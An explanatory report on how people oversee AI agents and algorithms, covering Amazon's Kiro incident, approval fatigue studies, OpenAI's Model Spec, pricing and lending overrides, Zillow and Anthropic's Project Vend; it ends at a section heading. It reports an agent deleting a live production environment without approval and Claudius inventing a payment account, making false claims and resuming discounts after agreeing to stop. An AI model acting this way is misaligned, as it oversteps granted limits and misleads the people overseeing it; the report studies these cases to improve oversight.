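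Two of the usual checks did not apply. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it takes any action, but Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the AI tools had the same permissions as whoever was operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

In its public reply, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI, and said any tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the brief interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem.

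These accounts are mostly consistent. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but she would have had to decide to do it. Here the agent made that decision, and the broad permissions meant that nobody had to approve it. Amazon has since addressed this gap by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon and the employees do disagree about an earlier incident. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot for engineers, had been involved in another disruption some months before. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon did not explain what happened in either statement.

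### The retail outages of March 2026

Four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week in March, according to Fortune (2026). In the longest, shoppers could not check out, see their account details or look up prices for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous "software code deployment".

Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, devoted the retail technology team's weekly meeting to the problem. An internal document for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to Fortune, CNBC and the Financial Times both saw the document, and CNBC reported that the reference to AI was gone before the meeting. The Financial Times reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that Treadwell's briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign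 off any AI-assisted change.

Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The public evidence does not show whether the sign-off rule ever existed. The newspaper quoted a document that Amazon has not published. Amazon knows its own rules best, but it also has a reason to play the matter down. The note may have announced a rule that never took effect.

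Such a rule might not have helped much with the wiki incident. A rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied, because a person made the change. If the rule covered all AI-assisted changes, a senior engineer would have seen this one, but she would have caught the mistake only if she knew the wiki was out of date. Amazon also says its systems let the error spread further than they should have, which suggests they need better limits on damage, whoever approves the change.

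### What defeats an approval step

An approval step works best when the reviewer knows something the agent does not, or when the request makes the consequences obvious. An engineer who read "delete the live cost-tracking system and rebuild it" would probably have refused at once or asked how long customers would be without it.

Broad permissions defeat the approval step because nobody receives the request. People may grant them deliberately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that by June 2026 almost half of the people who used its coding agent, Claude Code, from the command line had written rules letting some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that they amounted to allowing anything, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

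A person asked to approve a change can refuse it, but if the request is poorly explained, she lacks the information to know when she should. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) points out that someone reading a command in a terminal cannot instantly check whether a cloud role has too much power or how many folders a complicated pattern will delete.

As the number of changes grows, reviewers have less time for each one. Suppose a company has ten reviewers who can each spend two hours a day on approvals, or 1,200 minutes in total. With 400 changes a day, each change gets three minutes. If agents triple the number of changes, each gets one minute. To keep three minutes per change, the company would need 30 reviewers, or six hours a day from each of the ten.

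Missed errors can grow faster than the number of changes if reviewers have less time for each one. Suppose one change in 100 is dangerous, and a reviewer catches 60% of dangerous changes in three minutes but only 30% in one minute. The company could instead have software pick the riskiest 120 of 1,200 changes for a ten-minute review, which catches 90% of the dangerous changes it covers. Suppose those 120 include 10 of the 12 dangerous changes.

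| | 400 changes, 3 minutes each | 1,200 changes, 1 minute each | 1,200 changes, 10 minutes for the riskiest 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous changes | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Reviewers catch | 2.4 | 3.6 | 9 |
| Reviewers miss | 1.6 | 8.4 | 3 |

Tripling the number of changes makes misses more than five times as common. Sorting recovers most of the loss with no extra staff, but only if it identifies enough of the dangerous changes. If only four of the 12 dangerous changes were among the 120, the reviewers would catch 3.6, the same number as they would by glancing at every change.

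### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, stopping it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). The researchers conclude that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, so people move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience.

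That reading is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people monitor the agent well. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person already had enough help. The researchers acknowledge that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

In data from other companies' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may be least involved in the tasks whose mistakes are hardest to spot.

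When Claude Code asks permission for a single action, users say yes 97% of the time. This proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

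The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and 110 would still have got through.

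The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case for its own feature. A classifier that blocked everything would also score 100%, so the 89% means little without a count of the harmless commands it blocked. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block. Even so, the gap is too large for these objections to fully explain, and clicking through requests seems to be a poor defence. Auto mode also leaves more work to review at the end. Business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). In the example, 25% more changes would cut the time for each review from three minutes to 2.4.

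People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole job than when they review a single request. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users must reject a plan only because they want the job done differently, so the 39% figure does not prove that people would spot a dangerous plan. Still, a plan describes a purpose, which users can compare with what they wanted.

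People may also review finished code less strictly as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Over about seven months, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise.

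Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since people who merely trusted the agents more would approve more often but inspect just as closely. The argument is not strong, because better code also attracts fewer comments, the agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The median wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue was growing.

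Adding approvers who are further from the work does not seem to solve the problem. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes research in which DORA, a programme that studies software teams, found that approval by external boards in large companies slowed delivery without making systems more stable. It also cites Ben Green, who in 2022 examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and argued that weak oversight shifts the blame to whoever clicked "confirm".

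### Permissions, staged release and reversal

Approval is only one way to control what an agent does. With the alternatives, people make most of their decisions before the agent starts work or after it has acted.

| Control | What people decide beforehand | What people decide later | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Which changes need it | Whether each change goes ahead | The reviewer lacks time or information |
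| Limits on permissions | What the agent may read, change or delete | Whether to grant an exception | Somebody sets the limits too wide |
| Staged release | How large each stage is, and which measurements stop it | Whether to continue when the results are unclear | The measurements miss the harm |
| Reversal | What to back up and for how long | Whether to undo the change | Undoing it takes too long |

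Limiting the agent's permissions would have been the most direct protection in December. An agent that can read the live environment but change only a test copy cannot delete the live one, whatever it concludes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Engineers who tire of doing this have a reason to give the agent more access than it needs.

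Staged release works well against faulty code like the deployment that Amazon blamed for its six-hour outage. Suppose a shop handles 100,000 checkouts an hour, and a new version of its software breaks all of them. If the version goes first to 1% of the servers, and automated monitoring detects the failures and stops the release after 15 minutes, 250 checkouts fail. If it goes to every server at once and stays for six hours, 600,000 fail. Nobody has to understand the code to limit the damage, but a person must have chosen to measure failed checkouts. That measurement would miss a wrong price if shoppers still paid it.

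Being able to reverse some actions lets people save their attention for the ones they cannot undo. *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), by the design firm AI Guild Blue, sorts an agent's actions by stakes and reversibility. The agent carries out reversible, low-stakes actions without asking, and a person reads about reversible, high-stakes ones later in a digest. A fixed rule decides irreversible, low-stakes actions. Only irreversible, high-stakes actions wait for a person.

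This would make the queue much shorter. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. If the same share held for the 1,200 changes in the example, about ten a day would need a person, and the reviewers could spend two hours on each. The real saving would be less, because an action is a much smaller unit than a code change, but most of the reviewers' time would be going to changes they could undo.

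The December incident shows why reversibility shouldn't be treated as a yes-or-no question. AWS could reverse the deletion, but restoring Cost Explorer took 13 hours. A better test is how long the repair would take and what customers would lose in the meantime. By that test, a person should approve the deletion of any live environment. Anthropic similarly recommends that people using its product still review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

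### When the model should stop and ask

Agents can also reduce the burden on reviewers by asking at the right moments. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version adds guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

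Some of the rules depend on the model detecting a doubt. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compares the new text with the old and reports that a model should check with a person when it predicts she might not stand by her request on reflection. It should also ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed.

Other rules set a boundary in advance, and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives several examples. Before booking a business trip to London, the model has to propose limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish, and must not exceed them even if that would benefit the user. Another user asks it to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user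 will pay. A model with permission to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 still has to stop in some circumstances involving the supplier's bank details, since a spending limit does not prevent payment to the wrong account.

A rule to ask when in doubt helps only if the agent is in doubt, and Kiro had reportedly concluded that deletion was the best course. A boundary such as "change settings, but delete nothing" would apply no matter how confident the agent was.

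OpenAI has also moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects to a lower level, where users can explicitly override it. This lets an engineer accept a side effect she understands, such as ten minutes of downtime. But she may also agree to one she hasn't understood, so it matters more that the agent explains side effects clearly.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the Spec in which the model compares job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. An agent in Kiro's position could likewise have offered to repair one setting while the service kept running or to rebuild everything with the service offline, and estimated how long each would take. An engineer could then have made an informed choice between the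 two, but she would still have depended on the agent to list the options and might not have thought of a third.

Human agency is also one of the Spec's five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In Clubic's account, a model may help a user think twice about an angry email, but must not treat its prediction of what she wants as a decision she has made. OpenAI had said in March that it does not want models to pursue goals on their own, even the goal of benefiting humanity. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The drawback is that a model will sometimes carry out a poor instruction.

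Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue more than the Model Spec, which thezvi describes as a set of principles and rules of action. Rules are easier to check, since anyone can see whether an agent exceeded a $4,000 spending limit. Good character may be more useful in situations the rules don't cover, but a reviewer can hardly verify it from a single request.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. The researchers caution that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, which would add to the volume that makes people stop reading.

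OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An engineer cannot rely on the document to predict what an agent will do with access to a live system. The peer review that Amazon added after December does not require the agent to ask, but the second engineer needs time to read the request.

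## Retailers and lenders: managers overrule the algorithm

An engineer who approves an AI agent's change usually answers yes or no, but a manager at a retailer or lender more often sees a number, such as a price, an order quantity or a credit limit, and can replace it with her own. A few shops now let AI agents set these numbers, but in most companies a manager can still override at least some of them.

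Researchers can study these overrides closely because the results are also numerical. If a merchant keeps a product that the software would have dropped, the company soon learns whether the product made money. A company that follows the software in some stores and the merchant in others also learns which was right. Companies have run several such experiments. Their average results differ, but overrides usually helped in some recognisable kinds of case and did harm in others.

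### Merchants who kept slow sellers

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, but the merchants who managed the product range could keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the affected stores and the merchant's decision in the rest.

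The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profit on products whose sales were still growing, and the gain on each was about three times the loss on a mature or declining product. Growing products were probably well under a quarter of the total, since the average effect was negative.

One likely reason is that sales records reveal little about a new product. A part for a recent car model sells slowly at first because few of those cars have broken down yet. A merchant who knows how many of the cars are on the road can anticipate the demand. For a part that has sold for ten years, the sales record already reflects most of what she knows.

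A company in this position does better by limiting overrides than by banning them. Suppose an override gains $300 on each of 10 growing products and loses $100 on each of 90 others. Merchants who override the software on all 100 products lose the company $6,000. If the company allows overrides only on the growing products, it gains $3,000.

The online fashion retailer Zalando has gone further in separating helpful overrides from harmful ones. Algorithms set most of its prices, while managers monitor them and can intervene. In two field experiments covering about 700,000 products, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that some interventions improved the company's results and others harmed them. Software could predict which ones would help, so the company could accept those and block the rest.

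That would probably raise profits, but the manager would have authority only when her decision resembled earlier successes. Her knowledge may be most valuable when something new has happened. Zalando could let her insist on her decision in a limited number of cases and record the results.

Managers are also useful when software makes an obvious error. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook that pricing algorithms listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Someone with no special knowledge could catch these errors by checking prices before customers see them.

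Earlier studies had found that pricing algorithms can push prices up across a market. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose whether to use an algorithm and whether to keep control over its decisions. With these choices, the effect shrank considerably and in some cases reversed. Overriding an algorithm may therefore benefit customers even when it reduces the seller's profit.

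### Planners who adjust forecasts

Many orders depend on a demand forecast, which planners often adjust before ordering. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, along with the sales that followed. Software produced each forecast, and planners changed it if they expected something unusual.

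In three of the four companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast, and they were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues see this as a sign of general optimism.

The size of a planner's change to a forecast is probably a rough guide to how much she knows. If she has heard that a supermarket chain will run a promotion, she might raise a forecast of 100 packs to 180. If she raises it to 104, she has probably heard nothing specific and thinks 100 looks a little low. A company could ignore changes below some threshold and save its planners the time spent making them.

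Part of this study is probably out of date. According to Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, companies most commonly used a simple statistical method based only on a product's own past sales. A modern system that also receives the promotion calendar can forecast the 180 packs without help, which removes one of the planner's best reasons to adjust the forecast. The average gain at three companies may therefore be smaller today. The optimism is more likely to persist, because it comes from the planners.

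### When a second forecast is worth having

In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to combine two forecasts to minimize the error. Their rule also shows when a person's forecast can improve a more accurate one from a machine.

Suppose both forecasts are right on average. The machine's errors have a standard deviation of *a*, which is roughly their typical size, and the person's have a larger one, *b*. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is close to 1 if the person and the machine tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time, and 0 if their errors are unrelated.

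Give the person's forecast a weight *w* and the machine's forecast the rest, 1 − *w*. The variance of the combined error, which is its standard deviation squared, is:

(1 − *w*)²*a*² + *w*²*b*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rab*

If the person has no weight, this equals *a*². Giving her a very small weight changes it at a rate of 2*rab* − 2*a*². The error therefore falls only if *rab* is less than *a*², which simplifies to:

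*r* < *a*/*b*

When that condition holds, the best weight for the person is:

*w* = (*a*² − *rab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*)

Suppose the software's weekly sales forecast for the light-bulb shop has a typical error of 10 packs and the manager's has one of 20. The manager's forecast should get some weight only if *r* is below 10/20, or 0.5.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight for the manager | Error with the best weight | Error if the shop averages the two equally |
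|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 8.9 packs | 11.2 packs |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 9.8 packs | 12.4 packs |
| 0.6 | None | 10 packs | 13.6 packs |

At 0.6 the formula gives the manager's forecast a slightly negative weight, so the shop should leave her forecast out. Even at 0.3 her forecast improves the result by only 2%, and a simple average of the two forecasts is worse than the software alone in every row.

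The shop gains more when the manager has different information than when she has greater skill. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and she takes a forecasting course that cuts her typical error from 20 packs to 15. The best weight for her forecast is then 0.07, and the combined error falls from 10 packs to 9.97. If her typical error stays at 20 packs but she uses information the software doesn't have, so that the correlation falls to 0, the combined error is 8.9 packs. A manager who studies the same sales history as the software will mostly repeat its mistakes, however skilled she is.

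Unlike a weighted average, an override gives the manager's number all the weight, so it helps only in weeks when her error is likely to be smaller than the software's. Suppose that in five weeks out of 100 something happens that only she knows about, such as a competitor closing, and the software's typical error in those weeks is 40 packs while hers is still 20. The typical error over the 100 weeks is 13.2 packs if she never overrides, 10.7 if she overrides only in those five weeks, and 20 if she overrides every week.

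To measure the correlation between a manager's errors and the software's, a company has to record her forecast before she sees the software's. If the screen shows 84 packs and she then answers 86, her errors will closely follow the software's. A SOC could likewise record its analysts' verdicts before they see the machine's.

### What lenders know about their customers

A supplier that lets a business customer pay later is also a lender, and it may know things about the customer that no database contains. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 such suppliers, which together had close to 500,000 customers. The suppliers all used the same credit platform, where a neural network (software that learns patterns from past examples) estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time. The platform then recommended a credit limit.

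At the end of November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider, initially set to the recommended limit. They could move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation.

Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommended limits but did not lend more in total, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, the share of their loans that became overdue fell by 13% more than it did for suppliers without it. Most of this improvement came from private companies without social media accounts. For private companies with accounts, suppliers without the slider did just as well.

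The combination rule would predict this. The platform could draw on public information about most customers, so a supplier's opinion of them added little. But for a company with almost no public record, the supplier might be the only one to know that the owner had called to explain a late payment.

Costello and colleagues also found that suppliers with the slider took on worse payers when they had to compete for a customer. They may have done so deliberately, since their total orders grew 68% more than the other group's. A model that only predicts late payment does not account for extra sales that could offset that risk. The summary of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports stronger effects in competitive markets but does not mention the worse payment, so this finding is less certain.

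The experiment did not compare people with a machine working alone, because suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too. Before the experiment, the average loan differed from the recommendation by 62%. The platform did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. Costello served on the platform's advisory board.

Sutherland, in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether private information explains the result. The extra departures from the model mainly involved newer customers, about whom a supplier should know less. The slider may instead have drawn attention to certain accounts. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers carefully, while the model has little history on them to learn from. Both explanations are plausible, and two months of data are not enough to decide between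 them.

A newer study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), had better evidence of what loan officers know because it used their written comments. The records came from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. People made all its lending decisions until 2020, and AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back to make the decisions with the AI's recommendations available to them.

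The officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, which does not fit easily into a database. *Discussion* (2026), a set of slides commenting on the study, lists examples such as a firm's business prospects, family support and the reasons behind a lawsuit. The officers added less profit when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The study supports Costello and colleagues' main idea for a more recent system, although it was not a randomised experiment.

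Giving difficult cases to people can lead to worse decisions. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting (deciding whom to lend to and on what terms) earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones, where the algorithm's performance hardly changed. The gap was also wider where underwriters had more reason to put their own interests first.

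Companies often send exceptions to people because the cases are complicated. These results suggest that a lender should instead ask whether the person can learn something that the software cannot. Software may easily process an application with 40 pages of figures that a person would find hard, but a person may find it easier than software to assess a short application from a baker whose shop has just lost its main customer.

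Managers can also encourage officers to use what they know. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Prompting is easy, but it can help only if the officer has something to check the recommendation against. The law requires some lenders to involve a person in any case.

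### Do a person and an AI beat the better of the two?

If a company gave both forecasts the best weights, the combination could never be worse than the better forecast, because the company could give the other a weight of zero. In practice, combinations are often worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

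Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. According to MIT Sloan, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but the combination scored only 69%. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it can't tell and so replace some of the AI's right answers with their own wrong ones.

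Combining people with AI lowered performance on decision-making tasks but gave better results on creative tasks, such as writing text. There is much less evidence for the second finding, since only about one result in ten came from a creative task. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence level, made no significant difference.

The comparison is demanding. A company may not know in advance whether its staff or the software will do better, and combining them can protect it from choosing the worse one. The average also covers a wide range of results. Still, the comparison undermines the assumption that adding a person to a good system will make it better.

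Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. By the combination rule, it is now harder for a person to contribute. If the software's typical error in the light-bulb shop fell from 10 packs to 5, the manager's forecast would deserve weight only if the correlation was below 0.25, instead of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, her forecast would go from slightly useful to useless, even though it was as accurate as before. Similarly, in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the human testers added almost nothing to the automatic classifier.

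More recent field studies find a benefit that the rule leaves out. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank that gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and it made customers more likely to follow it, especially for riskier investments. These customers earned more as a result.

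The researchers conclude that customers followed the advice mainly because a person's involvement made it more appealing, not because they expected the combination to give better advice. That is a benefit when the advice is good, but customers would probably be just as willing to follow a banker who passed on bad advice.

### Zillow's managers overruled the algorithm and the analysts

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly from their owners, repairing them and reselling them. It announced the closure of this business, Zillow Offers, on 2 November 2021. Zillow said it had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to run the business safely. Later reporting showed that managers had been raising the prices that the software and the company's own analysts produced.

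In Zillow's original process, software estimated a home's value, pricing analysts adjusted the estimate, and an inspector worked out what repairs would cost. Parker and Putzier (2021), in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, an investigation for *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Zillow aimed to make no more than 2% on a resale, because sellers who felt cheated would put others off. It planned to earn its money from fees on a very large number of homes.

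In early 2021 Zillow was falling behind its purchase targets and its rival Opendoor. Investors suing the company cite a former data scientist who said the model had underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low. The company responded with an initiative called Project Ketchup, which Houston (2021) described for the property news site Inman. Zillow declined to comment.

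The system now automatically added a percentage to the analysts' prices. One of these add-ons could raise an offer by as much as 7%. Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of the year, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third.

For a home that Zillow expected to sell for $400,000, a 2% profit is $8,000 and a 7% add-on is $28,000. If the estimate was right, the add-on turned an $8,000 gain into a $20,000 loss, before fees and costs. If the model was 4% too low, a 4% add-on would have corrected it, and the other 3% was a $12,000 overpayment.

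Zillow's add-on also contained no information about any particular home, whereas a merchant who keeps a car part in one shop is using something she knows about that part. A percentage added to thousands of offers can correct a model that is too low on average, but only while the model stays too low by the same amount. When the market cooled, the add-on became a source of error.

Zillow's staff had limited power to resist this, and the best evidence concerns the price itself. Parker and Putzier reported that the system routinely overruled analysts whose job was to confirm prices. The investors' lawsuit cites a former analyst who could change other values in his pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on. He said weekly emails told him not to be "alarmed" if his numbers changed.

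Staff could object, and some did in meetings and on the company's internal chat. According to Parker and Putzier, their concerns went largely unaddressed, or they were told the model was working as intended. There is no public evidence that Zillow banned criticism of its prices or punished anyone for it. The former data scientist said the add-ons were no secret and were discussed at monthly planning meetings. The analysts therefore had the information and skill to recognise a price that was too high, but they lacked the authority to lower it, so their role was nominal.

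These accounts come from anonymous former employees, and no court has yet decided whether Zillow misled its investors. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial will begin in September 2027. Zillow does not seem to dispute that the add-ons existed, since it argued on appeal that it had first disclosed them in November 2021.

The add-ons were not the only cause of the losses. Zillow had a backlog of homes waiting for repairs, and each one cost money while it stood empty. According to a commentary in GeekWire, owners also had an advantage over the algorithm because they knew things about their homes that were missing from its data. Suppose Zillow's offers are $20,000 too high for half of a group of homes and $20,000 too low for the other half. The offers are right on average, but if only the owners with high offers accept, Zillow overpays by $20,000 on every home it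 buys. Analysts and inspectors are most useful here because they can notice problems such as a damp basement, while an automatic add-on makes the overpayment worse.

Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter, or about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. A Bank of America analysis reported by Fortune (2021) found that Zillow was listing its homes in Austin, Texas, for an average of 7% less than it had paid. The 7% matches the largest add-on, but this may be a coincidence because the market had also changed.

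Zillow could have measured the add-on's effect by leaving it off a random 15% of its offers, much as the car parts retailer followed its software in 15% of stores. Comparing the two groups would have shown how many extra homes the add-on brought in and, as those homes sold, how much each had cost the company.

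## Shops run by AI agents: what people still had to do

At Zillow, managers could overrule the pricing software whenever they wanted more homes. By contrast, in Project Vend, a very small trial that Anthropic ran in 2025 with Andon Labs, an AI agent was in charge of a shop and Anthropic's staff stepped in when something went wrong. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, has since put agents in charge of a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Much of the evidence comes from the two companies, but they have been unusually open about their failures.

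### A fridge in the office

The first shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and a tablet for paying. For about a month in spring 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. *Project Vend* reports that Anthropic told Claudius to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. It could search the web, send emails and change prices at the checkout. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its emails went only to them.

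Claudius did some of the job adequately. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch groceries when a customer wanted a particular chocolate milk, and it refused orders for harmful items. But the shop lost money, most steeply after an employee asked for a tungsten cube and others did the same. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold many at a loss.

Claudius also missed a profitable sale when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. At one point it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic could not fully explain why.

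The discounts were harder to fix. Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A human shopkeeper would probably have stopped after the first warning. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

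### The second phase

The business improved a great deal over the following months, during which Anthropic changed many things. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on the second phase, shows that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Claudius had also gained a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | Not measured separately |
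| Claudius always sees what each item cost | Meant to prevent sales at a loss |
| Claudius must research the price and delivery time before quoting | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| An AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, sets targets and rules on financial requests | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds |
| A separate agent designs and sells branded goods | Many of these products made a profit |
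| Andon Labs buys a laser engraver | Some tungsten cubes became profitable |

Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most effective changes. It does not try to measure how much the newer models contributed. That would have been hard, because the changes overlapped and the customers, who were Anthropic's employees, had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

Other evidence suggests that a newer model was not enough by itself. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents on six different models had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, the model Anthropic used at the start of its second phase, held a "happy hour" when everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck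 for that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, contributed little. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic suspects the business became profitable despite Cash. This is expected under the rule for combining forecasts, because Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots.

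Procedures and better information therefore probably account for a large part of the improvement, though nobody can say how large. Anthropic could have found out by giving the new model to one city and the new procedures to another. People wrote the procedures after watching Claudius fail. Like the Alibaba engineers who wrote the rules for automatic repairs, they were preventing a type of error rather than correcting one bad price.

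### Deals that people stopped

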